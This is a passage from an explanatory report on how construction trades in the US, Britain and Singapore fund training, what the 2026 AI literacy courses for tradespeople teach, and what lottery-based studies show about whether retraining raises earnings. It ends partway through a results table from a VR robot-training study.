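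A self-employed electrician has no employer to contribute to his training, and he may lose more in earnings than he pays in fees. If he bills $50 an hour, he loses $7,200 of work by attending 144 hours of classes, but only $200 by taking a four-hour course. Short online courses therefore suit the self-employed better than weekday courses at a training centre.

Non-union firms can register their own apprenticeships, often through the contractors' association ABC. Construction Executive reports that DEWALT is piloting AI training for apprentices with ABC's Central Florida chapter, using case studies from building sites. In DEWALT's survey, 87% of respondents wanted trade schools and technical programmes to teach AI, and 59% stressed hands-on training tied to real construction tasks.

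Many people who want to join a union programme can't get in either. Local 26 of the electricians' union, which covers Washington, D.C., and northern Virginia, received 5,000 applications for an apprenticeship class and accepted 880, according to *The Construction Industry Lost 1.4 Million Tradespeople in 18 Years*. Local 26 is in an area with unusually many data centres, so other locals may have fewer applicants per place. NABTU's president, Sean McGarvey, argues that unions could train more people if clients committed to projects earlier. A local union can recruit years ahead for a utility with a ten-year building plan, but a technology company may announce a data centre six months before work starts.

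Keeping classes small also protects existing members from sharing scarce work with too many newcomers. The shortage of electricians may therefore not help an unemployed taper who wants to join that trade.

### Britain's compulsory levy

The Construction Industry Training Board (CITB) collects a levy from building firms by law. Each year's levy is 0.35% of what a firm pays its employees and 1.25% of what it pays subcontractors when it deducts tax from their payments. The levy excludes payments to subcontractors whom the tax authority allows to be paid in full, according to CITB's *What you pay and why*. It also excludes the cost of materials that a subcontractor supplies, according to UK Construction Blog's *The CITB Levy Explained*.

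An employee on £40,000 therefore adds £140 to the firm's bill, and a self-employed plasterer paid the same amount for his labour, after a tax deduction, adds £500. The higher rate presumably makes firms that depend on self-employed workers pay towards training they seldom provide. The employee rate is much lower than the Denver electricians' contribution, which is about 2.3% of a median US electrician's wage. The two are not directly comparable, because the British government pays for much of the college teaching, while a joint fund has to pay for its own.

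Hansard's *Draft Industrial Training Levy (Construction Industry Training Board) Order 2026* (2026) records the debate on the current levy rules. Firms with a wage bill below £150,000 pay no levy, and those between £150,000 and £499,999 pay half. About 69% of eligible employers are exempt and another 15% pay the reduced rate, but all of them can claim grants.

A firm with four employees, each earning £35,000, has a wage bill of £140,000 and pays no levy. If it hires a fifth at the same wage, it pays a levy of £306 a year. If all five were subcontractors paid after tax deductions, it would pay £1,094 a year.

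CITB expects its levy to raise about £243 million a year. In 2024–25, CITB supported more than 30,000 apprentices and paid out almost £130 million in grants, including £60 million to small and very small firms. The levy thus moves money from large contractors to the small ones that train many of the industry's apprentices, which a voluntary fund probably would not do.

Employers, not workers, vote on the levy. In 2025, over 67% of levy-paying employers backed the proposals, and they accounted for almost 72% of the levy's value. CITB also said that 12 of the 14 industry organisations it must consult were in favour. The Construction Index reported that the two against were the National Federation of Builders and the Finishes and Interiors Sector. The latter's members include drywall contractors, so some of the firms most likely to need robot training belong to a group that opposed the levy.

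The levy covers non-union firms, which is its main advantage over the American funds, but it does less for the self-employed. CITB's grants go to registered employers, so a self-employed plasterer depends on a contractor to arrange and pay for his course, even though the contractor has paid levy on his work. A contractor who needs him for three weeks has little reason to train him.

Demand for CITB's services has risen by 36% since 2021 while levy rates have stayed the same, and it now exceeds the levy's income. The government plans to consult on merging CITB with the training board for engineering construction, in April 2027 at the earliest. A shortage of money makes expensive new equipment harder to justify, though neither the rise in demand nor a merger would by itself bring AI or robots into the courses.

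### Singapore's credits and worker levies

Singapore's government gives much of its training support directly to individuals. Citizens aged 25 or over get a SkillsFuture Credit, initially S$500, to spend on approved courses, and in 2024 those aged 40 or over received another S$4,000. The government also pays part of the fees. Since 2025, citizens aged 40 or over on certain full-time courses can claim half of their recent average income, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years in total. This replaces part of the pay they lose by retraining, a loss that American and British schemes mostly leave trainees to bear.

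Most of Singapore's building workers can't use these benefits because they are migrants on work permits. The government influences their training through the levy that firms pay for each migrant worker. From January 2024, the usual monthly levy was S$500 for a site worker classed as higher-skilled and S$900 for other site workers. A worker usually gets higher-skilled status by passing a trade test and meeting conditions on experience or pay.

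A contractor who gets a tiler through the test saves S$4,800 a year, which gives the contractor a reason to pay for the tiler's preparation. This incentive is stronger than a grant and does not require a union or a vote. But the contractor saves the same amount whether or not the tiler's work improves, and a migrant whose permit ties him to one employer may not be able to use his certificate to get higher pay.

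### What the AI courses teach

The largest AI training effort for US trades uses the joint funds' network. Microsoft and NABTU had trained 1,500 instructors by April 2026. That month, they opened free courses to apprentices and qualified workers on LinkedIn Learning, Microsoft's online course platform (Microsoft, 2026). Anyone who completes a course gets an AI literacy credential.

There are 1,500 instructors for 1,900 training centres, and each instructor would have to teach 200 apprentices to reach all 300,000. Construction Dive reported that the training began with data security and basic literacy before moving to practical uses, and that it has so far concentrated on the instructors' own work, such as writing lesson plans and quizzes. Tom Kriger of NABTU said the goal was to give instructors more time with apprentices. If it works, apprentices could benefit without using AI themselves.

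Microsoft and NABTU offer two online courses. *AI Foundations for the Skilled Trades*, for apprentices and qualified workers, explains how generative AI differs from ordinary software, then shows how to use Microsoft Copilot for daily logs, requests for information (formal questions to the designer about unclear drawings) and preparing tasks. *AI Fluency for Trades Educators* teaches instructors to plan lessons and write assessments with Copilot. The catalogue entry for the instructors' course lists evaluating AI's outputs among its aims. The entry for the workers' course mentions safety compliance but not checking answers against the code book, which matters more on site than writing a good prompt.

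Neither catalogue entry gives a running time, but similar courses are short. *AI 101 LinkedIn Learning Path* (2025), a reading list from the film and stage workers' union IATSE Local 478, includes an introductory course for business professionals that takes 2 hours 26 minutes. Microsoft lists four hours or more for its general course on AI productivity. A free commercial course for electricians and plumbers covers estimates, fault-finding and code requirements in two hours. Four hours is under 3% of the classroom time that federal standards recommend for one year of apprenticeship.

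A few hours of training in using a chatbot may be enough. The employed electrician in the earlier example spends two hours a week on documents and code questions, and someone who already uses a phone can quickly learn to draft a job report with a chatbot. The trade knowledge needed to judge a chatbot's answers comes from the rest of the apprenticeship.

The US Department of Labor has mostly supplied guidance. In February 2026 it issued an AI literacy framework, which it describes as voluntary (U.S. Department of Labor (2026)). The framework covers understanding AI, exploring its uses, directing it, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. In 2025 the department had encouraged states to spend federal workforce money on AI skills.

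In April the U.S. Department of Labor opened a website where apprenticeship sponsors can join an existing programme, create a new one or update a current one. Updating means adding AI tasks to the work on site or to the classes, according to the department's *Welcome to the AI in Registered Apprenticeship Innovation Portal*. This is the only option that makes much sense for an electricians' committee, since the trade already has a programme.

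It is less clear what the committee could add. The U.S. Department of Labor's *AI Courses to Consider Including in RA Programs, by Industry* lists one resource for construction, the Microsoft and NABTU course. The department says on the page that listing a course is not an endorsement. Two of the main sources of AI training for the trades in 2026 therefore lead to the same few hours of video about one company's product.

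### What the OpenAI agreement pays for

NABTU's March 2026 agreement with OpenAI is more about building work than AI skills. The two organisations agreed to cooperate on matters including labour standards, safety and workforce development for data centres and their power supply. OpenAI also promised to support TradesFutures, a non-profit that prepares people for union apprenticeships. The announcement does not describe any course in using AI.

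OpenAI is contributing $1.5 million to training and recruitment, according to GBCA's *OpenAI partners with building trades to support AI infrastructure growth*. That is 0.06% of what NABTU says its unions and contractors spend each year. The sum is also small next to OpenAI's needs, since the company estimates that its plans will require about 20% more skilled tradespeople than now exist.

The agreement may matter more for the jobs it brings. In April, NABTU (2026) announced the first project labour agreement under it, for a data centre in Michigan that is part of OpenAI's Stargate programme. A project labour agreement sets pay and conditions for every contractor on a site before work starts, and usually has them hire through the unions. This gives apprentices in Michigan somewhere to work, which a training grant can't provide.

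### Learning to run a machine

Using a chatbot and operating a robot take very different training. A layout robot, for example, drives across a bare concrete floor and prints the positions of walls and pipes from a digital drawing. Its operator has to line the machine up with fixed survey points, because a two-centimetre error in the setup would shift every wall on the floor by the same amount. The operator also has to check the first marks with a tape, notice when the drawing is out of date and keep other trades out of the way.

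A worker can learn to operate a machine only by using it on site, beside someone who has done it before. A quiz at the end of a video can't show whether he is competent. US rules for crane operators are a better model because they require a practical test as well as a written one.

Neither the Microsoft agreement nor the OpenAI agreement, as announced, includes training on specific machines. Such training exists mainly where a manufacturer and a union have dealt directly with each other, as the drywall finishers did with Canvas and the operating engineers with Built Robotics. It probably teaches more useful skills than a general course, but it reaches fewer people, and the skills lose value if contractors buy a different machine. A joint fund could reduce that risk by teaching the steps that most machines share, such as setting out and checking, which carpenters and surveyors' assistants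 already partly know.

### Retraining to enter a trade

Somebody who has lost an office job and wants to become an electrician usually starts with a pre-apprenticeship course, which introduces people to the trades and helps them apply for apprenticeships. TradesFutures has over 270 of these courses in 34 states, including in high schools, prisons and community organisations. More than 7,700 people enrol each year, or about 29 per course.

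The courses use the unions' Multi-Craft Core Curriculum, which covers subjects such as construction maths, reading drawings, tools and safety. It takes about 120 hours, or three weeks full time, though many programmes spread it over a longer period or add to it. Microsoft is now offering its AI training to all the programmes. Students usually earn no wages, although some programmes pay a stipend.

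Finishing the course doesn't guarantee an apprenticeship. Electrical programmes commonly ask for a high-school diploma, a pass in algebra and an aptitude test, and then rank the applicants by interview. NABTU's unions enrolled 88,000 new apprentices in 2025, and TradesFutures students would have filled fewer than 9% of those places even if all of them had become apprentices. Where a union local has five applicants for each place, a better-prepared applicant mostly gets a place that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

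An office worker who left a $70,000-a-year job to become an electrical apprentice would take a pay cut. In New York, apprentices earned $18 an hour in their first half-year under the 2022 to 2025 contract, according to the Joint Industry Board of the Electrical Industry's *1st Year 1st Half Apprentice Wage and Benefits*.

| Stage | Old salary | New pay | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks of pre-apprenticeship | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
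| First 26 weeks as an apprentice | $35,000 | $18,700 | $16,300 |
| **Total** | **$39,000** | **$18,700** | **$20,300** |

If she has already lost the office job to AI, her loss is smaller, because the apprentice wage should be compared with whatever else she could earn now. A labourer on the national median of $22.80 an hour would lose $192 a week at the same apprentice rate. That is less money, but he probably has less saved. Wages rise at each stage of the apprenticeship, so the cut shrinks with time, but people with a mortgage or children may still be unable to get through the first year.

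England's Skills Bootcamps last up to 16 weeks. The government pays most of the cost, and people who finish and want a new job get an interview with an employer. The bootcamps are easier to enter than an apprenticeship, but they are too short to replace the three or four years it takes to learn to wire buildings. They suit narrower jobs, which are often the ones machines could take over next.

### Whether a short course helps people who lose their jobs

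Washington (2026) sharply criticises the 2026 agreements in *OpenAI and Microsoft Promised AI Training for 3 Million Construction Workers*, a column on a small home-building website. He points out that the apprentices in NABTU's focus groups had already taught themselves to look up codes with AI, so an introductory course on AI comes late. He would prefer tools that compare the national electrical code with the edition a town has adopted, or spot warped timber in a photograph of a delivery. He also notes that the OpenAI agreement mentions "project entitlement", meaning permission to build, and infers that the company mainly wants the unions' help in getting data centres approved.

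The criticism of the content is fair. His inference about motive is plausible but, as he says, rests on public statements, and a company can want both permits and trained electricians.

He wrongly applies the 35% completion rate for multi-year apprenticeships to the 7,700 people on TradesFutures courses, and concludes that only about 2,700 finish and enter the trades. A course of a few weeks should have a much higher completion rate, but many of those who finish may not get an apprenticeship, so his estimate could be too low or too high.

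Microsoft's April announcement made only modest claims for the course. *Putting AI to work with the building trades* compares AI literacy with basic safety training and says the company doesn't want to turn electricians into software engineers. It suggests AI could help the owner of a small firm send invoices and find bids, and could translate instructions on site. Kriger expects AI to support craft workers' decisions more than to replace the workers. On that view, the course doesn't need to address displacement because the people who take it will keep their jobs.

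This holds for electricians learning to use chatbots, but it doesn't help a taper whose contractor buys a finishing robot. Counting him as retrained because he has a Copilot credential would be misleading. He needs a paid place in another trade or the skills to run the robot, and both cost far more than a free video. Abdelaziz (2026), in *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers*, similarly calls for national retraining for American workers in general, tied to jobs that will exist. Thorbecke (2026), in *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?*, likewise argues that upskilling has to lead to a job.

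Sponsors have so far published mostly enrolment figures, rather than results that could answer their critics: 1,500 instructors, 7,700 pre-apprentices and 88,000 new apprentices. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published an independent evaluation, a target for the number of workers trained, or the share of learners who found work or used AI correctly afterwards. *Knowing how to use AI tools is not the same as knowing* (Pham, 2026) proposes judging college AI courses by what students can do afterwards. A similar test for apprentices could give them ten building-code questions and a chatbot that gets two wrong, then check whether they catch both errors.

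The older schemes also have gaps in their outcome data. When Parliament debated the CITB levy, the Conservative spokeswoman Rebecca Smith asked what proportion of apprentices were still in work after 12 months, and the minister, Andrew Western, promised to write to her with the figure. American joint funds at least have to show federal or state reviewers how many apprentices finish.

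## Whether retraining leads to jobs and higher pay

Even knowing how many apprentices are still employed after 12 months would not show whether apprenticeships work, because some of them would have had jobs anyway. The most reliable way to estimate how trainees would have fared without a course is to find more suitable applicants than there are places, choose among them by lottery, and compare those who got a place with those who didn't.

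*Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* (Maguire, Freely and colleagues, 2010) compared applicants who won places on three US training programmes by lottery with those who lost. The 1,014 participants had earned an average of $9,872 in the year before they applied. In the second year after the lottery, the winners earned $17,673, or 79% more, and the losers earned $13,662, or 38% more. People often apply for training when they are out of work, so their earnings tend to recover whether or not they get a place. The training itself added about $4,000 a year, roughly half of the winners' total gain.

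Counting only the people who finish training is just as misleading. Suppose 100 apprentices each earn $40,000 before they start. The 45 who finish go on to earn $60,000, and the 55 who drop out earn $44,000. The sponsor can truthfully advertise a $20,000 gain for those who finish, but the average gain for everyone who started is $11,200. If the pay of similar workers who never applied rose to $46,000 over the same period, the apprenticeship added only $5,200 per starter.

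Comparisons between qualified tradespeople and graduates have the same weakness. Midwest Economic Policy Institute (2024) puts the average income of experienced journeyworkers (tradespeople who have finished their training) in Wisconsin's construction industry above $67,200, about the same as for people with bachelor's degrees. This average covers only people who finished training and stayed in the trade, so it is a poor guide to what a new apprentice can expect to earn.

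### Sector programmes tested by lottery

Sector programmes train people for particular jobs in an industry that is short of workers. Staff screen applicants, teach them job and interview skills, introduce them to employers and keep in touch after they start work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants, most of whom were on low incomes and had no degree. In the year after training, applicants offered a place by lottery earned 14% to 38% more than those who were not. Three of the evaluations ran for longer, and the gains in their latest years were still 12% to 34%. These averages include people who were offered a place but never took it up, so dropouts do not distort them.

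The table shows results by the kind of work people trained for. The first four programmes were all part of the WorkAdvance trial, and their figures are averages for the second and third years. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership (WRTP), an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, was part of Maguire's study, and its figures are for the second year.

| Programme | Work | People | Extra earnings a year | Clearly different from zero? |
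|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas | Computer support | 690 | $4,877 (31%) | Yes |
| Towards Employment | Health care, manufacturing | 698 | $1,532 (12%) | No |
| Madison Strategies | Transport, manufacturing | 697 | $870 (6%) | No |
| St. Nick's Alliance | Environmental clean-up, pest control | 479 | −$90 (−1%) | No |
| WRTP | Construction | 123 | $5,692 (37%) | Yes |
| WRTP | Health care | 137 | $2,923 (24%) | Borderline |
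| WRTP | Manufacturing | 75 | −$515 (−3%) | No |

Construction did best of the three Milwaukee tracks. The courses lasted two to eight weeks, and employers sometimes ordered one to fill specific vacancies. Winners and losers were equally likely to have a job at some point in the second year (88% of each group), and winners did not work significantly longer hours. Winners earned more mainly because they got better jobs. In the second year, 45% of them worked in a job that paid at least $13 an hour, compared with 22% of losers. Sixty percent of winners gained a construction certificate, for example in asbestos removal, compared with 12% of losers.

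The estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only 123 people. The true gain could be anywhere from a few hundred dollars a year to more than $10,000, and the lead over health care could easily be due to chance. The study began in 2003 and followed people for two years, so it gives little idea of how they coped when construction work collapsed later that decade.

St. Nick's Alliance in New York is the other programme close to construction, because it trained people to remove hazardous materials. It moved people into that work, but the jobs paid about the same as those they would otherwise have had. Workers who remove hazardous materials averaged $32,838 a year nationally, while the network administrators that Per Scholas trained averaged $62,944. So a course is unlikely to raise a worker's earnings if the job it leads to pays no better. However good the teaching, a displaced taper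 who learned to run a drywall robot would lose income if the new job paid less than his old one.

### Why some programmes worked and others did not

All the applicants had passed the screening before the lottery, so screening alone cannot explain why winners did better than losers. Screening probably makes employers more willing to trust a programme's recommendations. It also limits who the results apply to, since programmes usually required sixth- to tenth-grade reading or maths, and some required a drug test. A programme that admitted everyone might do much worse.

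Help finding a job does not seem to be enough without training. The Ohio and Oklahoma programmes initially tried placing about half their participants in jobs straight away, but staff found this worked poorly and switched to training people first. Later participants gained more than earlier ones, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Credentials seem to matter because they let workers take their skills to another employer. As explained earlier, building firms hesitate to teach skills that competitors can hire away, but programmes with outside funding don't face this problem. Katz and colleagues also describe later trials that support this. An Illinois manufacturing programme raised the share of people with a certificate by 55 percentage points and earnings by 28%. Three health programmes produced no detectable gain in earnings, and in those trials the lottery losers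 had found nearly as much training elsewhere.

Per Scholas has the longest follow-up of the four WorkAdvance programmes. It cost about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars, and people who won a place by lottery earned about $42,000 more over ten years than those who lost, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, paid for the long-term follow-ups. The winners earned 15% more in the eighth year but only 5% more in the tenth, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. CLEAR's *Employment and earnings effects WorkAdvance demonstration after seven years*, from the US Labor Department's evidence clearinghouse, attributes the average earnings gain across the four sites in the seventh year to Per Scholas. It also reports no effect on whether people had a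 job that year.

More expensive training can also pay off. Year Up, a year-long programme for young adults that includes a six-month internship, cost a net $23,135 per person and produced benefits worth $38,484 within five years. Its participants were still earning 30% more than the comparison group in the seventh year, according to Arnold Ventures (2026).

A lottery can't show whether the winners took jobs that other people would have got. Katz and colleagues cite a French experiment with job-search help, where participants took jobs from other job seekers in areas of high unemployment but not in areas of low unemployment. In construction, training another electrician in an area with unfilled data-centre jobs probably raises employment, but training another framer while housebuilding is shrinking may mostly change who gets hired.

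### Apprenticeship and who finishes it

Evidence on registered apprenticeships is weaker because employers and committees pick the applicants they think best, so apprentices differ from other workers from the start. The US Department of Labor launched the American Apprenticeship Initiative in 2015 to spread apprenticeship to more people and industries. Katz, Lerman and colleagues (2022), in *Did Apprentices Achieve Faster Earnings Growth Than Comparable Workers?*, followed apprentices in the initiative for two and a half years after they registered and found that their earnings grew by 43%, compared with 16% for similar workers. The U.S. Department of Labor (2022) warns that this comparison does not estimate the programme's impact. Every apprentice had an employer who had chosen to invest in them, and many of the comparison workers did not.

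Abt Global's *Apprenticeships Help Workers, Employers* reports that apprentices at first earned less than comparable workers but later overtook them. Only 8% of the apprentices were in construction-related industries, so this result mostly reflects other kinds of work.

According to Labor Department figures, apprentices' earnings rose by 22% in construction, to $54,734, and by 174% in computing, to $61,835. These figures imply starting earnings of about $44,900 in construction and $22,600 in computing. Computing apprentices gained more mainly because many had been earning very little.

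Walton, Gardiner and Barnow (2022), in *Expanding Apprenticeship to New Sectors and Populations*, found that about two-thirds of apprentices who finished their training stayed with the employer who had trained them. That may be less common in construction, where an employer's work can run out when a project ends.

Many construction apprentices never finish. *Factors associated with construction apprenticeship completion in the United States* covers 335,212 people who were apprentices between 2012 and 2023. By the end of that period, 24.8% had completed, 40.1% had cancelled and 35% were still training. The often-quoted completion rate of 25% is too low because it counts everyone still in training as a failure. Leaving them out gives 38%, which is also too low. Dropouts tend to leave early, while finishing takes about four years, so almost everyone who has left a recent intake is a dropout.

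A fairer method is to follow apprentices who start in the same year until nearly all have finished or left. Social Finance's *Reaching one million active apprentices starts with retention* does this for all occupations and reports that 46.8% of those who started in 2017 completed their programs within six years. It also reports that the federal database lacks long-term outcomes and doesn't always match state records.

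Retention in Wisconsin's construction apprenticeships did not change between the 2020 and 2023 intakes. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Apprenticeship Cancellation Rates By Committee* (2026) shows that between 25% and 26% of each intake cancelled within the first two years. By January 2026, 37% of the 2020 starters had cancelled, compared with 34% of the 2021 starters and 32% of the 2022 starters, but the later starters had had less time to drop out.

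About 70% of the cancellations among Wisconsin apprentices who started in 2020 came in the first two years. Aspen Institute's *Apprenticeship* describes the same pattern across the building trades, with many people leaving during their probationary period. Women, minorities and apprentices with less formal education leave more often. Cancellations also rose in the recession after 2008 because there was less work. An apprentice who quits a programme may stay in the trade with another contractor, so a cancellation is not always a loss to the industry.

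It is harder to say whether union or non-union programmes train people better. The Midwest Economic Policy Institute reports that joint union and employer programmes in Wisconsin spend $5,600 per construction apprentice and employer-only programmes $1,200, but spending doesn't measure how well apprentices are trained. Construction Executive's *Merit Shop Apprenticeship Program Enrollment Up 60%, Growing Faster Than Unions* reports that the number of people completing non-union programmes rose by 47% from 2020 to 2025, compared with 19% for union ones. Non-union enrolment grew by 60%, and many of those apprentices have not been training long enough to finish. JFF's *Reaching the goal of one million apprenticeships* reports that in March 2026 the Labor Department issued guidance on publishing completion rates, which may eventually allow a proper comparison.

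British evidence has the same gap. The Construction Skills Fund, a £22 million government scheme that began in 2018, set up 26 training hubs on or near building sites in England to prepare newcomers for site work. It didn't assign places by lottery, so the number of trainees who found work doesn't measure the hubs' effect, since many would have found work anyway.

### Manual workers who have to change occupation

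The programmes above mostly move people with low earnings into a first decent job. A 50-year-old bricklayer who earns a good wage but has bad knees is in a different position. The best evidence on workers like him is *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025), a study of people in Denmark who had worked steadily until an accident at work limited what they could do.

Some of the injured workers took a degree, but simply comparing them with those who didn't would mislead, because the ones who enrolled may have been healthier or more determined. The researchers instead used a difference in admission rules between trades. Danish carpenters can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, while landscape gardeners, whose training is otherwise similar, would first need three more years of school. People don't choose a trade at 17 with a later injury in mind, so this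 difference in access is close to accidental.

Most eligible workers still don't enrol, so the researchers have to scale up the earnings difference between the two groups. Suppose eligibility leads ten more of every 100 injured workers to take a degree, and average earnings across all 100 are $3,000 higher. Those ten must account for the whole $300,000, or $30,000 each. The calculation fails if carpenters' earnings recover better than gardeners' for some other reason, such as having more supervisory jobs open to them.

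Injured workers who retrained moved from disability benefits into full-time jobs and earned 25% more than before their accident. Similar workers without access to a degree ended up on disability benefits. In an earlier version of the paper, Humlum and colleagues estimated that retraining subsidies paid for themselves four times over, and concluded that too few injured workers retrain, especially in middle age. In *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato found that retraining also prevented one case of depression for every three injured workers, and the same number among their partners.

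These are the largest gains for manual workers in any of the studies, but they came from several years of higher education that built on what a worker already knew, as when a carpenter becomes a construction architect. The accidents happened before chatbots existed, and such office jobs are more exposed to AI than the trades, so the same move might pay less today.

The US studies of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) cover workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The programme paid for training and extended their unemployment benefits. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used the fact that officials assigned each group of laid-off workers to an investigator more or less by chance, and some investigators approved more cases than others. If two similar factories closed in the same year, the workers from only one could get help because their investigator was more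 lenient.

Hyman used earnings records to follow more than 300,000 displaced workers. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly gain fell to zero by the end of the decade. He concludes that the lasting part of the gain came more from training than from the extra benefits. His estimate applies to borderline cases, where approval depended on which investigator handled the claim, and may not hold for workers whose claim any investigator would have approved.

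*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) reached a less favourable conclusion than Hyman. It matched participants with similar people claiming unemployment benefit and found that participants were still earning less four years later. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* cites this and three earlier evaluations as grounds for ending the programme. Hyman's method is more convincing because TAA applicants had often lost jobs in disappearing industries, and matching on age and past pay may not capture how poor their prospects were. Four years is also a short time to judge training that can take two or three.

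TAA stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Even before then, it would not have helped a taper who lost work to a robot, because workers had to show that foreign trade had caused their job loss. It also offered older workers wage insurance as an alternative to retraining. If they took a new job at lower pay, they could claim a subsidy for part of the difference (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*). This could suit a 60-year-old bricklayer better than a four-year course. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recommends that any scheme for workers displaced by AI combine compensation with help to adjust.

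### Workers from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of training and AI exposure, covers public training in the US from 2012 to 2024. It compares trainees with similar people who used the same public employment services but got only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of people from AI-exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of that improvement came from people moving into less exposed work.

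The sample contains few obvious tradespeople. One of the researchers told Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common exposed jobs were customer service, cashier and clerical work, while movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers were among the least exposed. Building workers would probably fall into the less exposed group, whose gains from training were high throughout the period.

In the first version of the paper, Hyman and colleagues found that training raised pay 29% less for people from AI-exposed occupations who aimed for AI-intensive work than for those who took more general training. This is a reason to doubt that AI skills are the best thing to teach someone who has lost their job to AI. An electrical apprenticeship may be a better choice for a displaced office worker than a course in prompting.

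These results are less reliable than those from lotteries. Matching can't fully account for motivation, and people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who only want help with a CV. The gains were also largest when employers were very short of staff. US hiring has slowed since then, so people who finish a course now may do less well.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates which workers would cope best with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 23.9 million are in occupations whose workers have an above-average ability to manage a job change. About 3.3 million are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. The index rates occupations on workers' characteristics and uses no data on actual retraining.

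### A payback calculation

A hypothetical drywall taper considering becoming an electrician earns $22.80 an hour, the median for a construction labourer, or about $47,400 a year. Apprentices start on a fraction of the full electrician's rate. In this example, he would earn 50%, 60%, 70% and then 85% of the electricians' median of $29.71 an hour over four years.

| Year | Pay as a taper | Pay while retraining | Difference | Running total |
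|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $47,400 | $30,900 | −$16,500 | −$16,500 |
| 2 | $47,400 | $37,100 | −$10,300 | −$26,900 |
| 3 | $47,400 | $43,300 | −$4,200 | −$31,000 |
| 4 | $47,400 | $52,500 | +$5,100 | −$25,900 |
| 5 | $47,400 | $61,800 | +$14,400 | −$11,600 |
| 6 | $47,400 | $61,800 | +$14,400 | +$2,800 |

If *D* is the length of the training in years, *C* the total earnings lost by the end of it and *G* the yearly gain afterwards, the time to break even is

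$$T = D + \frac{C}{G} = 4 + \frac{25{,}900}{14{,}400} \approx 5.8 \text{ years}$$

His age determines how many years he will benefit from the gain. The next table assumes he retires at 62. The last column assumes, more pessimistically, that the gain shrinks steadily and runs out ten years after he qualifies, much as the gains from TAA did.

| Age at start | Years as a qualified electrician | Net gain if it lasts | Net gain if it fades |
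|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33 | $448,000 | $53,000 |
| 45 | 13 | $161,000 | $53,000 |
| 55 | 3 | $17,000 | $13,000 |
| 57 | 1 | −$12,000 | −$12,000 |

Money that arrives later is also worth less. At an interest rate of 5%, the lasting gain at 45 falls from $161,000 to about $87,000, and the gain at 55 falls to about $8,000.

These figures assume he finishes. Suppose instead that he has Wisconsin's 37% chance of cancelling, and that if he cancels, he leaves after one year and returns to his old pay. The expected gain before interest then falls to about $95,000 at 45, which is still worthwhile. At 55 it falls to under $5,000, which one winter with little work could wipe out.

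The result depends even more on what would have happened to his old job. If robots have cut his pay as a taper to $18 an hour, he loses much less by starting again and breaks even in just over three years. The office worker in the previous section never breaks even if she gives up a $70,000 salary, because the median electrician earns less than that.

Short courses pay back much faster. Participants in Milwaukee's construction track earned about $3,800 more than the comparison group in the first year, even counting the time they spent in training. But the track helped people on low incomes reach an ordinary building wage, and a taper who already earns that wage would not gain as much from eight weeks of training.

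### Applying these results to AI courses

None of these studies tested an AI course for tradespeople. The successful programmes lasted weeks or years and moved people into better-paid jobs, whereas Microsoft's course for the building trades lasts a few hours and prepares people to carry on in their current jobs. Its certificate does not raise the pay of an apprentice on a union pay scale.

Free online courses are also hard to evaluate. If researchers assigned places by lottery, applicants who lost could watch the same videos at home, so the researchers would probably find no difference between the two groups, as with the health programmes where unsuccessful applicants trained elsewhere.

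A self-employed electrician who gives up four hours of paid work for a short course on using a chatbot needs only a small benefit to make up for it. If the course saves him an hour of paperwork a week and he fills that hour with paid work, he recovers the lost income in four weeks. He gains nothing from the course if he would have learned to use the chatbot without it.

Robot-operator courses resemble the successful programmes more closely, especially if a contractor has promised to hire those who pass. But few contractors own the machines, and a certificate for one manufacturer's model is less useful for moving between employers than an electrician's licence. Results from computer-support training in the Bronx are a poor guide to how many robot operators the drywall trade will need.

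A proper trial of AI training is feasible. Suppose a course raised qualified electricians' pay by 2%, or about $1,200 a year. If their pay typically varies by $15,000 either side of the average, researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each group to detect the gain reliably. The union training centres have more than enough people for this, and could introduce the course in a random order so that everyone eventually gets it. For apprentices on fixed pay scales, researchers would do better to measure mistakes on code questions, hours per job and how many finish their training.

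## Whether training makes workers more willing to accept AI

A course that doesn't raise workers' pay could still be worth running if it made them more willing to use new tools. The argument is that training builds workers' skill, which gives them confidence and trust in the tool, and that confident workers worry less about losing their jobs and so resist less.

The effect of training is likely to shrink at each step from skill to confidence, insecurity and finally resistance. Suppose a course raises skill by one standard deviation, a measure of how much workers typically differ, and half of each change carries over to the next step. Confidence would rise by half a standard deviation, insecurity would fall by a quarter and resistance by an eighth. A trial would need about 1,000 workers in each group to detect a change that small, and the main experiment with construction workers had 25 in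 each.

### Two hours with a demolition robot

Adami, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) recruited 50 workers from building projects at the University of Southern California for *Impact of VR-Based Training on Human–Robot Interaction for Remote Operating Construction Robots*. The study used a Brokk 110, a remote-controlled robot that breaks up concrete with a hammer on an arm. Half of the workers, chosen at random, trained in virtual reality. They wore a headset, walked on a treadmill and used the robot's real controller to drive a simulated robot. The other half learned from an experienced trainer with the actual robot, in groups of about six. Both courses took two hours and covered the same material. One worker left the virtual-reality course because he was uncomfortable with the equipment.

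| Average rating out of 5 | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot, virtual reality | 2.81 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
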